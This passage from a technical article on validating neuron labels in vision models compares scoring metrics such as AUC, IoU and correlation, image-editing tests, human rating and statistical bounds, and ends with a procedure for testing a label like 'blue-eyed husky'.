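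A good CoSy score is also weak evidence that a label fits real photographs. Across neurons, AUC and MAD correlated only weakly with the SigLIP score.

### Editing the concept out of a picture

Editing a photograph can, in principle, change only the concept, whereas a drawn picture differs from a photograph in many ways at once. Zaigrajew and colleagues studied a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes. They prompted an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove the labelled object from photographs that activate a neuron, then measured the activation again. Removing volcanoes brought one neuron's activation close to zero, and removing steam trains did the same for another.

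Other edits went wrong. For neuron 168, the editor left the object in some of the pictures. For neuron 489, the edits changed unrelated features, and in one of six pictures the activation rose. The edited image also sometimes had a different resolution from the original, which alone may lower the activation. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed this when they tried to run the test on more images, and conclude that someone has to inspect the edits by hand. Otherwise, a drop in activation could come from the editing, and if the activation doesn't drop, the object could still be there.

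Even a clean edit may leave the label uncertain. Removing a volcano also removes a mountain, so the activation would fall just as far if the neuron responded to mountains in general. Similarly, removing a blue-eyed husky would lower the activation of a neuron that responds to all huskies, dogs or animals, so a test of "blue-eyed husky" has to turn the eyes brown and leave the dog in place.

### Asking people

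Perhaps the most common test shows people a neuron's strongest pictures and asks whether the label describes them. People can judge many concepts that SigLIP cannot recognise, although skin lesions or butterfly wings may require an expert. But this measures only

P(concept present | neuron active)

which is perfect for "animal" on a neuron that responds to pets. Raters would also have to see pictures that leave the neuron quiet. That costs more, and for a rare concept most random pictures show nothing of interest. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest showing extra active pictures and then correcting for it by giving each rating a weight. If raters see one in five of the active pictures and one in a hundred of the others, a rating of an active picture counts 5 times and any other rating 100 times. As of 2025, they knew of no study with human raters that used a score able to detect both labels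 that are too broad and labels that are too narrow.

Some studies instead compare the label with people's descriptions of the neuron. This assumes that each neuron has one correct description, which is doubtful for polysemantic neurons and for those that respond to visual patterns without a name.

People can also judge a concept that has no name. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed raters pictures that strongly activate a neuron and asked whether a new picture was similar. If the raters' choices agree with the neuron's activations, the neuron responds to something people can see. This test doesn't check any particular label, but its result is useful to know before looking for one.

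The pictures should come from more than one dataset, no matter who rates them. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a study of BERT in which neurons seemed to stand for a clear concept based on the inputs that activated them most in one dataset, but for something completely different in another.

### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores in two tests. In the first, described earlier, they deleted half of a known concept's labels to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the second, they added the concept's label to random inputs until it was twice as common, to imitate a label that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests.

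A fall counted only if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in each test, both on real neurons and on simulated ones that match their concept perfectly. The table gives the share of real neurons for which selected scores fell.

| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | passes |
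| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | passes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | passes |
| AUC, as used here | 53% | 100% | misses narrow labels |
| MAD | 60% | 99% | misses narrow labels |
| Share of active inputs with the concept | 99% | 0% | misses broad labels |
| Correlation on strongest and random inputs | 88% | 60% | misses broad labels |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | misses both |

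Only the first five passed. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the concept values predict whether the neuron is active. The average precision that Beattie and colleagues used for SAEs measures the reverse, how well activations predict the concept. This reverse metric passed on real neurons and failed only on simulated ones whose concept appears in about half of all inputs, so it is a reasonable choice for rare concepts.

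Most failures occur because the concept is rare. Take a neuron that is active on exactly the inputs with its concept, and let γ be the share of such inputs. Deleting half of the labels lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5, whatever γ is. AUC falls from 1 to

1 − γ / (2(2 − γ))

If the concept is in half of the inputs, AUC drops clearly, to 0.83. If it is in 1% of them, AUC is still 0.9975. The inputs that lost their label now count as negatives even though the neuron is active on them, but they are few compared with the thousands of negatives on which it is inactive.

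Random deletions may not resemble real mistakes, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated both tests using the WordNet tree. They replaced a correct broad category with its largest subcategory, and a correct class with the smallest category above it. The results were similar. Replacing a category with its subcategory lowered IoU for 92% of neurons but lowered AUC for only 54%, so AUC is a poor guide to whether a neuron responds to a whole class or only part of one.

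They also checked how well each score ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU, 0.76 for AUC and 0.67 for the share of active inputs with the concept. Cosine similarity came second, but adding the same constant to every activation reduced its result to almost nothing, even though the next layer could cancel that change. Most of the neurons tested were output neurons, so the order of these scores may differ for hidden ones.

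All these comparisons used correct annotations. Correlation does not prevent errors if SigLIP supplies the concept values and misjudges the pictures. With generated pictures, the control photographs are missing labels from the start, and CoSy's AUC and MAD tolerate this only because they are insensitive to missing labels. One solution is to combine sources, as Huang and colleagues did. They used generated inputs to measure how often the concept activates the neuron, and a model's judgements of existing inputs to measure how often the concept is present when the neuron is active. They then calculated an F1 score from the two measures.

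### A high AUC with 15% precision

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures show a blue-eyed husky. A neuron is active on 90 of them, and also on 495 of the other 9,900, a false alarm rate of 5%. If activity is simply on or off, the scores for "blue-eyed husky" are:

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 90 / (90 + 495) | 0.15 |
| IoU | 90 / (100 + 495) | 0.15 |
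| Correlation | from the same four counts | 0.36 |

Precision here is the share of the neuron's activating pictures that show the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues call this "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of the activation. About 85% of the pictures that activate the neuron don't show the concept, even though the AUC is high, at 0.93.

It also matters which images cause the false alarms. Suppose the collection also has 550 brown-eyed huskies, and all 495 false alarms are among them. The neuron is then active on 90% of blue-eyed huskies and 90% of brown-eyed ones, so it responds to huskies regardless of eye color. Among the 650 huskies alone, the AUC for blue eyes is exactly 0.5.

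The high AUC comes entirely from the 9,350 pictures without a husky. The comparison should therefore use only husky pictures, just as a probe's negatives should come from within the class.

### The best of 20,000 phrases

A method that tries many labels will find some that match by chance. Take 1,000 pictures and a neuron that has nothing to do with any phrase on a list. The correlation between its activations and one phrase's scores will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about

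1 / √1000 ≈ 0.032

The largest of 20,000 independent values from a normal distribution is typically about four standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring phrase would therefore have a correlation of about 4 × 0.032 = 0.13, even though every phrase on the list is wrong.

Real phrases overlap in meaning, which reduces the number of independent attempts and lowers this figure somewhat. But a few pictures with extreme activations can produce larger chance correlations than expected under a normal distribution. Using more pictures lowers the figure, to about 0.02 with 50,000.

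As with long formulas, the more direct remedy is to test the winning phrase on new pictures. Only one phrase is tested this time, so its expected correlation is zero if it is unrelated to the neuron, and a correlation of 0.13 on another 1,000 pictures would be strong evidence that the two are related. For LINE, the new pictures must be either newly generated images, preferably from another generator, or real photographs.

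### What a statistical guarantee covers

Yan and colleagues turn the effect of a long list into a formula. Their bound on the error of AUC for one concept appeared earlier. For a search over |C| candidates, they divide the accepted chance of error δ among all of them, which gives

r = √( log(2|C|/δ) / (2ρ(1−ρ)n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen label's true score is at most 2r below that of the best candidate on the list.

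For a class with 50 pictures among 50,000, the error for a single concept was 0.19. If there are 20,000 candidates, all equally rare, r rises to 0.37. The guarantee then allows a gap of 2r, or 0.74, which is wider than the useful range of AUC (0.5 to 1), so it is worthless here. Reducing the gap to 0.1 would take about 2.7 million pictures, including some 2,700 of each concept. Testing one chosen label on fresh data needs far fewer pictures, because |C| is then 1 and r is not doubled.

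The amount of data needed also depends on the score. In Yan and colleagues' simulation of a concept found in 0.1% of inputs, AUC needed far more data than IoU to get close to its true value. Accuracy needed the least, but it fails to detect labels that are too broad or too narrow, so its small statistical error is not a good reason to choose it.

Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They draw 100 new datasets from the original, each the same size as the original and allowing repeats, and run the labelling method on each. They then list the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. A long list of unrelated labels is a good reason not to trust any of them. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's, which included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

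They can bound the probability that such a list contains the right concept, assuming that the right concept is among the candidates and its true score exceeds every other candidate's by some margin. Both assumptions are doubtful for concepts that a hierarchy lacks. If "floppy ears" is missing from the candidates, "dog" may score highest in all 100 runs and look stable. Resampling also reuses the same pictures, so the mistaken label "dog AND brown" from the earlier example would also keep scoring highest.

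### A procedure for a concept below the leaves

Suppose that a method has proposed "blue-eyed husky" for a neuron. These steps combine the checks above:

1. *Write down the rival labels.* "Husky" is broader, "husky in snow" might go together with blue eyes, and "blue eyes" would include Siamese cats. To find more rivals, pair each strong picture with the most similar picture that leaves the neuron quiet, as Bouanani and colleagues do. Don't use these pairs for scoring. Since the quiet pictures were chosen for their low activation, the AUC would be close to 1 whatever the concept.
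2. *Collect fresh pictures from within the class.* Find, for example, 100 blue-eyed and 100 brown-eyed huskies from a source that the search did not use, with similar coats, poses and backgrounds in both groups. Two people should sort the eyes without seeing the activations. If they often disagree, the concept itself needs a clearer definition.
3. *Calculate the AUC within the class.* By Yan and colleagues' bound for a single concept, the error with 200 such pictures is at most 0.19 in 95% of cases, so an AUC above 0.69 is good evidence of a difference. A random collection in which 1% of pictures show the concept would need about 5,000 pictures for the same error, and most of the comparisons would be with things other than huskies.
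4. *Intervene.* Edit brown eyes to blue and blue eyes to brown, and keep the resolution the same. As a control, make an edit of similar size elsewhere, such as changing the colour of a collar. Someone should reject the failed edits before looking at any activations. The eye edits should move the activation in the expected direction, and by clearly more than the control edits do.
5. *Look beyond the class.* Test blue-eyed cats and other dogs. Then take a random sample of all the pictures that activate the neuron, including weakly, and count how many show a blue-eyed husky. This gives the precision, and it may reveal a second, unrelated concept.
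6. *Allow for no label.* Set the pass marks before step 3. If the within-class AUC is near 0.5 and the eye edits have no effect, try "husky" and test it in the same way. If the AUC is high but the edits have no effect, the neuron may respond to something that accompanies blue eyes, and the label is still wrong.

If no candidate label passes, the neuron should stay unlabelled. The images that activate it most strongly, shown beside similar images that don't activate it, are more useful to later researchers than a wrong label.
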